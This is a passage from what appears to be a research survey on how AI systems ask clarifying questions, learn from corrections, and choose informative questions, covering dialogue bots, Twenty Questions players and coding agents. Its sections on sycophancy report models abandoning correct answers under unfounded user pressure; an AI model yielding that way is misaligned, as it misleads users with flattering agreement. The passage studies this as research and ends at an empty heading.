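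Li and colleagues also let the bot learn when to ask. It gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and lost c points, between 0 and 2, for asking a question. Asking was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than c/2. The bots learned to roughly follow this rule. When c was low, a bot that couldn't read the misspelled words always asked, and one that could read them didn't. As c rose, the bots asked less, and those that needed help became less accurate.

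Crowd workers taught two versions of the bot, one that always asked questions and one that never did. Asking raised accuracy from 30.8% to 79.7% when a fact was missing, and from 71.2% to 77.4% when the bot checked whether a fact was relevant. These figures are from the best of ten runs for each version, so typical results were probably lower.

The teacher in these experiments could tell the bot the answer. Mazumder, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Lifelong and Interactive Learning of Factual Knowledge in Dialogues*, assume that the user doesn't know the answer but may know related facts. Their system, CILK, stores each fact as two entities and the relation between them, such as (Boston, is located in the country, USA). Suppose a user asks which country Boston is in, and neither Boston nor the relation is in CILK's store. CILK asks for an example of the relation, and the user says that London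 is in the UK. It then asks for a fact about Boston, and the user says that Harvard University is there. CILK adds both facts to its store and infers that Boston is in the USA.

CILK represents each entity and relation as a list of 250 numbers, which it adjusts as it learns. For an entity h and a relation r, it scores every possible answer t:

S(h, r, t) = Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ

CILK gives the answer with the highest score, or declines to answer if that score is below a threshold. The threshold is halfway between the average scores of right and wrong answers in earlier checks. CILK asks users about any entity or relation it has not seen before, and about the 20% of known entities and relations on which it has done worst so far. Choosing the worst 20% is close to uncertainty sampling, but it relies on past results instead of the model's confidence.

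A simulated user provided at most one example of the relation and three facts about the entity per question. CILK got 25.3% of questions right on the WordNet collection and 17.2% on Nell, counting those it correctly declined to answer. When it asked only about things it had never met, it scored 23.5% and 15.8%, so also asking about things it had met added less than two points. When the relation was familiar but the entity was new, it was right only about 5% of the time on either collection, even after asking. A few facts are apparently not enough for it to learn a new entity. CILK also answered about two thirds of the questions for which its store did not contain the right answer.

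### Asking beforehand or correcting afterwards

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of starting a correction. The researchers gave agents a memory for each user's preferences. One agent could ask before acting, one received corrections after mistakes, and one had both. After a learning period, the agents did new tasks without help. The users' preferences then changed, and the researchers repeated the learning and the test. The table shows the share of test tasks done correctly.

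| Agent | Household tasks | After preferences changed | Shopping | After preferences changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks beforehand | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Is corrected afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The agents learned more from corrections than from questions, and adding questions to corrections gained them at most 3.4 points. The agent that could only ask had trouble when preferences changed. If its memory held a note that a user's favourite drink was Coke, it treated "Bring my favorite drink" as clear and didn't ask, even after the user had switched to Sprite. A system that asks only when it is unsure can't find this kind of error. On household tasks, the agent ended up doing worse after preferences changed than the agent with no memory.

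Questions did prevent mistakes early on, when the agents knew nothing about their users. The table leaves out mistakes made while learning, and an agent that learns only from corrections has to make mistakes before it can improve. The simulated users also noticed every mistake, which favoured the agents that learned from corrections.

### When the user is wrong

All these systems store what users tell them. Mazumder and colleagues assume that users tell the truth, and suggest confirming new facts with other users. TeachMe's simulated user supplied only correct facts. Real people are less reliable, as the students who debugged ontologies showed. A false fact in a shared memory can also cause TeachMe to make errors on later questions, including those from other people.

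*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats a correction as a claim that may be false. Its agent, GAVA, does household tasks in a text simulation, where it reads descriptions and issues commands. A simulated speaker tells it where an object is. Every true claim has a false version that names another place. GAVA can accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker again.

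GAVA picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Let π be the probability that the claim is true and C the loss from a wrong decision. The expected loss is (1 − π)C for accepting the claim and πC for rejecting it. In one example, the speaker claims that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. With π at 0.5 and C at 1, accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5, while the loss is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so GAVA looks. It finds the cabinet closed, opens it, sees only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. With these losses, GAVA should look unless it is at least 90% sure that the claim is true or at least 90% sure that it is false.

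Looking always showed whether a claim was true in this simulation, because the description of an open cabinet lists everything inside. The harder tests used speakers whose replies were sometimes unclear or wrong, and gave 1 penalty point for each action and 6 for each wrong decision. When GAVA treated every claim as equally likely to be true or false, it chose to look in 306 of 340 cases and made no wrong decisions. It averaged 1.8 fewer penalty points per case than a version that could ask but not look. A version that trusted the speaker's replies completely made wrong decisions in 7.6% of cases.

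GAVA then used training games to learn where objects are usually found, so it could judge some claims without checking. This saved about half a unit per case compared with checking every time, but GAVA made four wrong decisions in 340 cases. A repeat on 308 other cases gave similar results, again with four errors, while a version that relied only on the usual places made 32.

The repeat did not settle whether a system should check the world or ask the speaker again. GAVA's cost was 0.21 units lower than that of an equally informed version that could only ask, with an uncertainty range from 0.63 lower to 0.22 higher. The two tied in 63 of 77 situations. Every version completed every task, so a wrong decision only added steps. No people took part, and each claim was a simple sentence about one location.

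### Agreeing too easily

An agent that accepts every correction will agree with users who are mistaken, a fault that language-model researchers call sycophancy. The opposite fault is stubbornness, which means refusing a correction that is right. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) tested seven assistants for both faults and found that a model's willingness to change its answer didn't show that it could tell good corrections from bad ones.

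Training a model to resist unfounded corrections can also make it less likely to accept valid ones. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models. When a user suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason, the models abandoned 17–74% of their right answers. When the researchers supplied a note with real evidence, the models corrected 54–64% of their wrong answers, but only 40–56% when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion. On a fact-checking test, training one model to resist pressure cut its unjustified changes by 33 percentage points, but also cut the rate at which it accepted real evidence by about 50 percentage points.

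Training on both kinds of case together reduced the problem but did not remove it. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion*, an article from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, reports better results from a similar method. The method raised a Llama model's accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4% to 77%, and the model still accepted valid corrections. Newer models also resist misleading persuasion better. In *PARROT* (2025), GPT-5 followed a confidently stated false answer 4% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4.

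Even an objection without evidence can help, because it makes the model think again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told small models that their answer seemed wrong and asked whether they were sure. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers the model then corrects, and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

When the model Qwen3-4B had room for a full reply, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 66% to about 72%. When Lee limited it to very short replies, it corrected only 12% of its wrong answers and its accuracy did not improve.

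Lee challenged every answer, but a user who can spot errors mostly challenges wrong ones. With the same c and k, a system that is right 90% of the time would lose about 8 points if the user challenged every answer. It would gain about 3 points if the user challenged every wrong answer and one in ten of the right ones.

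## Language models that question a user to find out what is meant

When all the possible answers are known in advance, a system can ask questions until one answer is clearly the most likely, instead of answering first and letting the user correct it. *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* tests this on two tasks. In the first, someone with a phone problem types a short request, such as "Travel out of country", and the system has to find the right page among 517 on the help site of the phone company Sprint. In the second, a person describes a bird, and the system has to identify its species from 200 possibilities.

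The questions are also fixed in advance. Experts tagged the help pages by topic, and templates turned the tags into questions such as "Is it about international roaming?" Crowd workers then marked which answers fitted which pages. The questions about birds came from an existing collection that labels the colour and shape of each part of a bird.

The system first gives each page a probability based on how well the page's text matches the request, and it updates these probabilities after every answer. A small neural network then decides whether to ask another question or return the most likely page. If the system asks, it picks the question with the highest expected information gain. In training, the researchers gave the network 20 points for returning the right page, and took away 10 for a wrong page and 1 to 5 for each question.

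| Share of requests answered correctly | Help pages, simulated users | Help pages, people | Birds, simulated users | Birds, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 38% | 30% | 23% | 20% |
| Random questions | 39% | not tested | 25% | not tested |
| Questions chosen without using the request | 46% | 45% | 29% | 28% |
| Most informative question, fixed number of questions | 71% | 56% | 39% | 37% |
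| Most informative question, network decides when to stop | 79% | 59% | 49% | 45% |

Random questions hardly helped, probably because most tags are unrelated to a given problem, so the answer is predictably "no". With people, the full system scored 14 points higher on help pages and 17 higher on birds than the system that chose questions without using the request. Each system had only 55 to 60 conversations per task, so chance could explain either gap. People answered three questions on average, while the simulated conversations had up to five, which may partly explain why the results differed between real and simulated users.

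### When the model makes up the list

Most requests don't come with a list of possible answers. Someone who types "Give me some gift ideas" could have many different intentions, and nobody has recorded how people with each intention would answer each question. A large language model can suggest possible intentions, write the questions, and estimate how a person with a given intention would reply. This lets the system handle requests that nobody prepared for, but the user's true intention may not be among those the model suggests.

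Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built such a system on Lindley's idea of choosing experiments by what they are expected to reveal. Their main test was Twenty Questions, a game in which the player has to identify a secret animal, celebrity or thing by asking up to 20 yes/no questions. Suppose the system has already learned that the secret person is a man born in the 20th century. Its next turn has five steps:

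1. **List candidates.** The language model writes a varied list of at least 15 people who fit the answers so far, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy and Elvis Presley. The system then checks each one against every earlier answer and drops those for which the model gives that answer a probability below 0.2. Candidates from the previous turn stay if they fit the latest answer. All remaining candidates get the same probability.
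2. **Propose questions.** The model writes 15 questions that should divide the list roughly in half.
3. **Estimate the gain.** For every pairing of a question with a candidate, the model gives the probability of a "yes". The system calculates each question's expected information gain from these numbers.
4. **Ask.** It asks the question with the highest gain. If only one candidate is left, it asks whether that is the answer.
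5. **Update.** It adds the answer to the record and returns to the first step.

Much of the system's success depends on the first step. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 names from a model one at a time, a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, made up most of the draws. The model also proposes candidates that contradict earlier answers. GPT-4o-mini, for example, proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male and associated with civil rights. Without the check against earlier answers, GPT-4o's success at guessing animals fell from 93% to 25%, below the 45% it achieved when simply told to ask good questions.

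### Uncertain answers that reveal nothing

The third step uses a rearranged version of the formula for expected information gain, which gives the same result:

EIG(q) = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pₙ)

Here pₙ is the model's prediction of the answer if candidate n is the right one, N is the number of candidates, and p̄ is the average of the N predictions. The first term measures how uncertain the answer is before asking. The second measures how uncertain it would still be if the system knew the right candidate. The difference between them measures how much the answer is expected to reveal about which candidate is right.

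The second term is easy to leave out. Earlier systems that used language models in this way generally assumed that each candidate fixes the answer completely, which makes the term zero. The best question is then the one whose answer is hardest to predict. In the paper's example, the celebrity questions compare like this:

| Question | Uncertainty of the answer (bits) | Uncertainty left if the person were known (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
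|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The answer to the metal question is almost as hard to predict as the answer to the Europe question. But the model can't predict which kind of metal Barack Obama or Hugh Laurie prefers, so neither answer narrows the list. In the extreme case of a coin toss, the result has a full bit of uncertainty whoever the secret person is, so the two terms cancel. Similarly, a system meant to learn someone's taste in films could waste a turn asking about their favourite ice cream.

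Both terms of the full formula use the same predictions, so adding the second term requires no extra predictions from the language model. In the celebrity games, GPT-4o succeeded 64% of the time when it chose questions using the first term alone and 86% of the time using both.

### What the calculation adds

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 secret targets of each kind. Another language model, which had been told the target, answered their questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

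| Targets and model | Told to ask good questions | Told to reason before asking | Splits the list evenly | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, GPT-4o | 45% | 62% | 83% | 93% |
| Animals, Llama | 8% | 19% | 49% | 63% |
| Celebrities, GPT-4o | 45% | 63% | 63% | 86% |
| Celebrities, Llama | 10% | 16% | 35% | 58% |
| Things, GPT-4o | 34% | 49% | 40% | 64% |
| Things, Llama | 10% | 10% | 12% | 26% |

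Across all 18 combinations of model and target, BED-LLM's success rate was about 40 percentage points higher than that of plain prompting. The method that splits the list evenly used the same checked list of candidates and gained 25 of those points. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping an explicit list of candidates that fit the answers, and the other 15 points came from calculating the information gain properly.

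Results were much worse when the language model used its own judgement to pick the most informative question from the same list of proposals. GPT-4o guessed 70% of the animals and 50% of the celebrities this way. Because of the calculation, BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to play all 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting.

The advantage remained when one model asked the questions and another answered them. This matters because a real user won't answer as the questioning model predicts, though two language models may still be more like each other than like a person.

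A second test was on film recommendations. The researchers used another model to turn the ratings of 200 real film-watchers into written descriptions of their tastes, and a language model answered questions as each of these people would. The system asked five multiple-choice questions, always with "none of the above" as an option, and recommended ten films, which the answering model scored from 1 to 5 against the description. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from plain prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions. The advantage was clearest when different kinds of model asked and answered. Choosing questions only by how uncertain the answer was gave no improvement over plain prompting.

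### Good questions, wrong answers

A system can lose a game of Twenty Questions by asking poor questions or by drawing the wrong conclusion from good answers. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these two failures separately. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, two sizes of Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20B in all settings, and some other models, including Gemini-3.1-Pro, in only a few. The tests covered mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and Twenty Questions.

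In Twenty Questions, uncertainty about the target fell quickly in the early turns and often levelled off later. The models ruled out most of the possibilities with broad questions, then had trouble separating the similar ones that remained. Later questions were also more likely to have no clear yes-or-no answer for the remaining candidates. Twenty evenly balanced answers can distinguish about a million targets, so the limit on questions doesn't explain the models' failures.

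Models that asked more informative questions generally guessed the target more often, but models whose questions were about equally informative still differed a good deal in how often they were right. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished conversation and asked each to name the target, the stronger models did better. This fits the finding that GPT-4o, without BED-LLM's check, proposed candidates that contradicted the answers it had received.

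The researchers measured informativeness over a pool of candidates that stood in for everything a model might consider, since nobody can list it all. To check the measure, they asked people to choose the better of two questions without seeing the scores. People chose the question with the higher score in 76.5% of 200 pairs.

The other tests had a known set of missing facts, so the researchers could tell exactly when a model had learned enough. For example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it has gills, it is the shark and no more questions are needed. Identifying the turtle takes three facts: it has no gills, lays eggs, and has no feathers.

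On logic problems, the models almost always recognized when a problem was incomplete, but they underestimated how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model correctly named the smallest set of facts that would settle such a problem more than 40% of the time, and telling the models the size of the set helped only a little. The same models solved the problems when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so they failed because they did not identify those facts.

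For 12 of 14 models, conversations that began with a poor question but recovered on the second ended with enough information almost as often as those that started well, with a gap of at most five percentage points. The more facts were missing, the more closely success correlated with the number of questions asked. In medical tasks based on diagnostic guidelines, the right order of questions can depend on earlier answers. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. Models that asked in the wrong order reached fewer correct conclusions, even when they eventually learned everything they needed.

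### Training a model to ask

BED-LLM leaves the language model unchanged and does a long calculation at every turn. Three papers from July to September 2026 instead train a model to ask good questions directly. They differ mainly in their criteria for a good question.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, moved BED-LLM's calculation from each question into training, which is what "amortising" means here. Their method, ASIG, rewards a question for its expected information gain, estimated as in BED-LLM. A second reward gives 5 points for guessing the secret correctly and subtracts 1 for every other question. This second reward also includes the points from the next two questions. For the first half of training, only the second reward counted, because the untrained model rarely made a specific guess.

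Two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, were trained on 1,000 secrets from 20 categories, such as fruit and rivers, and tested on other categories.

| Success rate | Before training | After training | BED-LLM, rebuilt by Hartmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Smaller model, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
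| Larger model, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| Larger model, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

In one game, the answer was a honey bee. The untrained larger model found out that the animal was a plant-eater that lived in groups, then used 13 of its 20 questions to ask about kinds of mammal, from deer to hippopotamuses. The trained version started with "Is the animal a mammal?" and identified the bee with its eleventh question.

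The trained models were 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM because they write one question and ask it. They beat it on animals and lost to it on plants. But the rebuilt BED-LLM did worse than the untrained larger model on animals, which never happened in Choudhury and colleagues' tests. In those tests, BED-LLM raised even the small Llama model's win rate from 8% to 63%. The two papers used different models, and Choudhury and colleagues counted a game as won if the system's best guess at the end was right, even if the system had not yet asked about that guess. The comparison between ASIG and BED-LLM is therefore weak.

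The skill also did not carry over much to other subjects. On MediQ, a simulated medical interview, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger model's hardly changed. Hartmann and colleagues have not yet tested how much of the improvement in Twenty Questions comes from the reward for information and how much from the reward for guessing.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) derives a training signal without human labels. It gives the same request to five language models, groups their answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. If the answers agree, the request is probably clear, while higher entropy means it may be more ambiguous. A request with entropy above 0.45 counts as needing a question. A four-to-one split already gives about 0.5, so one disagreeing model is enough to pass the threshold.

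Models can also agree because they share an assumption, so a separate model judges whether the request lacks something important. Another model decides when the two tests disagree. For requests that need a question, the system writes three, each about a different missing detail. A simulated user answers each one, and the five models try the request again. The question that leads to the most agreement among their answers becomes the training example. This resembles expected information gain, but it uses one simulated answer per question instead of averaging over the possible answers.

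After training on about 10,000 of these examples, a model with 8 billion parameters needs only one step to decide whether to ask a question and what to ask. On CLAMBER, a general test of clarification, it judged correctly whether a question was needed 65.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% for an untrained model of the same size and 64.2% for an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples. It did slightly better than the earlier system on one of two other tests and slightly worse on the other.

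Across the three tests, models trained on questions chosen by the drop in disagreement asked about the right missing detail 55–72% of the time, compared with 43–51% for models trained without that selection. A language model scored each question by comparing it with a reference. Yang and colleagues also had experts and ordinary users compare CLAIM's replies with those of other models, and CLAIM won more comparisons than it lost against most of those models. Nobody answered CLAIM's questions and continued the conversation, so the study doesn't show how much the answers would have improved the final result.

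*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a system in which a model answers questions about documents and tables and may first ask a simulated user what was meant. The system scores this clarifying question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A frozen copy of the model calculates that probability with and without the reply, and the reward is based on the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1, and if the probability stays the same, the gain is zero.

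A second reward trains the model to ask only when a request is ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear request. It gets 0 for answering a clear request directly, so it can't earn this reward by never asking.

In one example, the user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with columns for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked "Which period are you asking about?" and gave the correct one.

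CIGAsk's largest version scored 0.795 out of 1 for its answers on PACIFIC, a test about financial reports. The model it started from, which never asked anything, scored 0.581. The same model scored 0.177 when instructed to ask before every answer, though it had not had the first stage of training. Removing the reward for useful replies lowered CIGAsk's score to 0.744. Removing the reward for knowing when to ask lowered it to 0.736 and cut the share of ambiguous requests the model asked about from 87% to 17%.

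CIGAsk still asked too often. It asked about 26% of clear requests, and only 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about three in five of CIGAsk's questions were unnecessary. PACIFIC's score doesn't account for the burden this puts on the user.

### The candidate that never reaches the list

All these estimates of information gain are averages over possibilities that language models generated. Suppose the animal is again a honey bee, and a system like BED-LLM lists only a deer, a sheep, a horse and a goat. "Is it a horse?" has an expected gain of 0.81 bits, while "Is it a mammal?" has an expected gain of zero because every candidate predicts a "yes". Yet the answer to the second question, "no", would show that the whole list is wrong. A system that chooses questions by information gain would therefore pass over the most useful question, even if it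 calculated the gain more accurately.

MacKay noted this weakness in 1992. Statisticians call it misspecification, and *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) warns that it makes the beliefs a system reaches by updating on new data unreliable or biased. The help-page system avoids it because the right page is always one of the 517.

BED-LLM partly protects against this by asking the language model for new candidates at every turn, so the bee can join the list later. Honest answers will also eventually rule out every mammal and empty the list, though by then the system has used up several questions. How well this protection works depends on the model's ability to think of the right answer. BED-LLM was least successful with things, the broadest category, where its six models found between 26% and 64% of the targets, compared with 63–95% of the animals. The success rates don't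 show how many games it lost because the target never got onto the list.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a similar player that relies even more on its list of candidates. It considers up to 15 questions, all written to split the current candidates into two roughly equal parts, so it is unlikely to propose a question that has the same answer for every candidate. When two candidates are left, it asks whether the first is right, which is the best question only if one of the two is the secret animal.

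In Twenty Questions, the player learns when a guess is wrong. An assistant that has narrowed "some gift ideas" down to one intention acts on it, and discovers a mistake only if the user points it out. Open questions can help because they allow answers the model never considered. A user asked "Which period are you asking about?" can name any year, whereas "Do you mean 2018?" allows only a yes or a no. The calculation leaves out this advantage because it counts only the answers predicted from the listed candidates. A "none of the above" option, like the one in the film test, gives multiple-choice questions part of the same advantage.

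CIGAsk needs no list of candidates during training because it checks each reply against the known correct answer. Every training example must include that answer and a label marking whether the request is ambiguous. After training, the model has neither, and it can ask only about the gaps it has learned to detect.

Another remedy is to take the candidates from a source other than a language model. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) uses a database of linked medical facts. When someone asks whether a food is safe, the system asks about health conditions that the database connects to the question, and it can ask about a whole family of conditions at once. It still picks the question with the highest expected gain, and its choice does not depend on which language model writes the conversation. The candidates are limited to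 what the database contains, but experts can inspect and extend it.

The answers are the other weak point, because a simulated user always has a reply, while a person looking for a gift may not have decided on a budget. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through tasks with a GPT-4o agent, and the paper concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for them. Of the systems in this section, only the 2019 classifier was tested with people, and it did worse with them than with simulated users.

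## Coding agents that ask before or during a task

A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, edit them, and run commands and tests. A program called a harness carries out each step the model proposes and returns the result, often dozens of times in one task. When a request leaves something out, the agent can guess, search the files or ask the user.

An agent can often find missing information by searching. If a bug report doesn't name the function at fault, for example, the agent can run the program and find it. Other gaps concern decisions that nobody has written down. In a study described in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), developers had to restrict a website where any logged-in user could view every paper. An agent can read the code to learn how the site stores users and papers, but the files don't contain the rule for who should see what.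 If the agent invents a rule, the site may run without errors and still show papers to the wrong people.

A coding agent that guesses wrong can waste a lot of work because it builds its later steps on the guess. Automatic tests can check the finished software, so researchers can measure whether an answer improved the result, not only whether the question sounded sensible.

### Which missing details cost most

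Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for a coding agent. The agent's tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests, called issues, with tests that a correct fix must pass. Experts had earlier marked 112 of the issues as badly incomplete and explained why. From their notes, the researchers identified six kinds of missing information:

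- error information, such as the message the program printed when it crashed
- implementation details, such as which function to change and how
- the software versions and settings in use
- steps that reproduce the problem
- the behaviour the user expected
- outside references, such as a link to documentation

GPT-5 then rewrote each issue three times, leaving out some of these each time. An agent built on the open model Seed-OSS-36B tried 700 of the rewritten issues without asking any questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

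The researchers divided this loss among the six kinds of information by fitting a model that predicts success from the information present, then calculating Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when one kind of information is added, over every order in which the kinds could be added. Error information scored highest, at 0.183, while implementation details scored 0.098 and expected behaviour 0.057. An error message often names the file where the program failed, which may be why it helps so much. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the researchers treat the order as a trend.

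They also conclude that the information users most often leave out isn't the information that matters most, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for this. Its list of categories has error information missing from 65% of the 112 issues and expected behaviour from 33%, while its discussion swaps the two figures. If the list is right, error information is both the most valuable kind and the one most often missing.

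### What a user can answer

A question about something important is wasted if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about the 500 incomplete issues, and counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to share four features:

| Feature | Answerable | Unanswerable |
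|---|---|---|
| Asks for something the user can copy and send | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asks for an exact value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Asks for as little as possible | a ten-line script that shows the fault | a description of the whole architecture |
| Asks for something the user can do or see | the output of a test command | what would happen after a redesign |

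The answerability test only approximates what a real user could answer. They could run a command and report a result that the original issue never mentioned, or they might have forgotten something that it did mention.

The researchers first trained CLARITI, which has 8 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples of good questions. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that averages four scores for each set of questions:

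r = ¼ (new + varied + answerable + relevant)

Each set of questions is scored on four measures in order. The first is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the issue the model was given. The second is the share that are neither generic nor repetitive, and the third is the share that the full issue answers. The fourth is the average importance of the information requested, using weights from the Shapley analysis. A set that falls below the threshold on any score earns no reward, and the remaining scores are not calculated. Without this rule, the model could score well on answerability by asking about facts it had just read. Rewarding the agent's final success would have been simpler, but it would have required complete runs of the agent at every training step.

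The table shows the results on 250 issues. A simulated user answered all the questions from the full issue before the agent began work.

| Who wrote the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share of questions answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | none |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | none |

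CLARITI solved three more issues than GPT-5, effectively a tie, while asking 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the loss caused by missing information. About one of its three questions per issue had an answer, compared with about two of GPT-5's five, so each useful answer helped CLARITI more. CLARITI asked about errors in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

The agent was weak by current standards, since it failed to resolve most issues even with the full text. A stronger agent might infer more of the missing details, which could change the ranking of what to ask about.

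### Why more questions may not help

In the tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share of answerable questions fell. A model that asks more questions has to move on to details the user is less likely to know. The agent also has to read every reply, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that useless replies distract it.

For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked for a minimal project and the intermediate file. It also asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting program that few users would know. CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions, all of which were in the full issue. On another issue, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and GPT-5 nano asked only redundant ones, while CLARITI asked nothing.

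When the researchers removed answerability from the reward, the success rate fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. They take this as proof that unanswerable questions do harm, but something else about the retrained model's questions must have changed too. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano solved 29.6% of tasks with the same 34% share.

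### Telling the agent that the user is busy

CLARITI had to ask all its questions at the start, but the agents tested in *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) could ask at any point through a tool called `ask_user`. The tasks came from three existing collections covering code repair, office work in a simulated company, and the use of online tools such as databases. The researchers removed one or two pieces of information from each request. These could be about the goal, a constraint such as a budget, an input such as the location of a file, or the context, such as which team "the team" means.

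They then ran agents on the shortened requests and labelled a gap critical if every run failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if the agent always filled it correctly. They discarded requests that had turned into different but complete tasks. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" without the age range becomes a valid request for all users. This left 285 variants, of which 121 were critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

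A simulated user knew the missing information and answered only questions about it. The table shows some results, and a task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Tasks and model | Full request | Incomplete, cannot ask | Incomplete, can ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Online tools, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
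| Online tools, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| Code repair, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Code repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

On the online-tool tasks, asking recovered a little over half of the loss. On code repair, only GPT-5.2 asked often, and only it gained much. On the office tasks, the gains were only 4 to 7 points. The scores in the first column are perfect because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models had solved at least once. Part of the drop is therefore due to chance on a second attempt.

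Small gains may also be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on code repair, yet its average partial-progress score was 7 points higher when it had the tool for asking questions.

Replacing a detail with vague words could be harder for agents than deleting it. Agents noticed a missing detail more easily, but when given a phrase such as "the file", they often confidently chose the wrong file.

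Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. In one version, the user was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. In another, the user was working on other tasks but available. In a third, the user was sitting with the agent, waiting to answer, and they instructed the agent, "Do not guess."

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average score |
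|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent asked more questions when asking was less of a burden on the user, but by a rough estimate the additional questions helped less. A gain of 16.7 points over 300 runs equals about 50 completed tasks, or 0.40 of a task per question. When the agent knew nothing about the user, it asked 62 more questions, which added about 0.32 of a task each. When the user was waiting beside it, it asked another 80, which added only 0.09 each.

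If an interruption subtracts a tenth of the value of a finished task, as in the room-booking example, the agent did best when it knew nothing about the user. Telling it that the user was a busy executive helped only if an interruption subtracts about a third of that value or more. Pu and colleagues did not measure how much an interruption subtracts.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on the online-tool tasks, but Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions. A language model reviewed the runs in which agents asked questions. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of those runs, while Gemini 3 Flash failed to ask for something it needed in 31%. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one.

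### When an answer still helps

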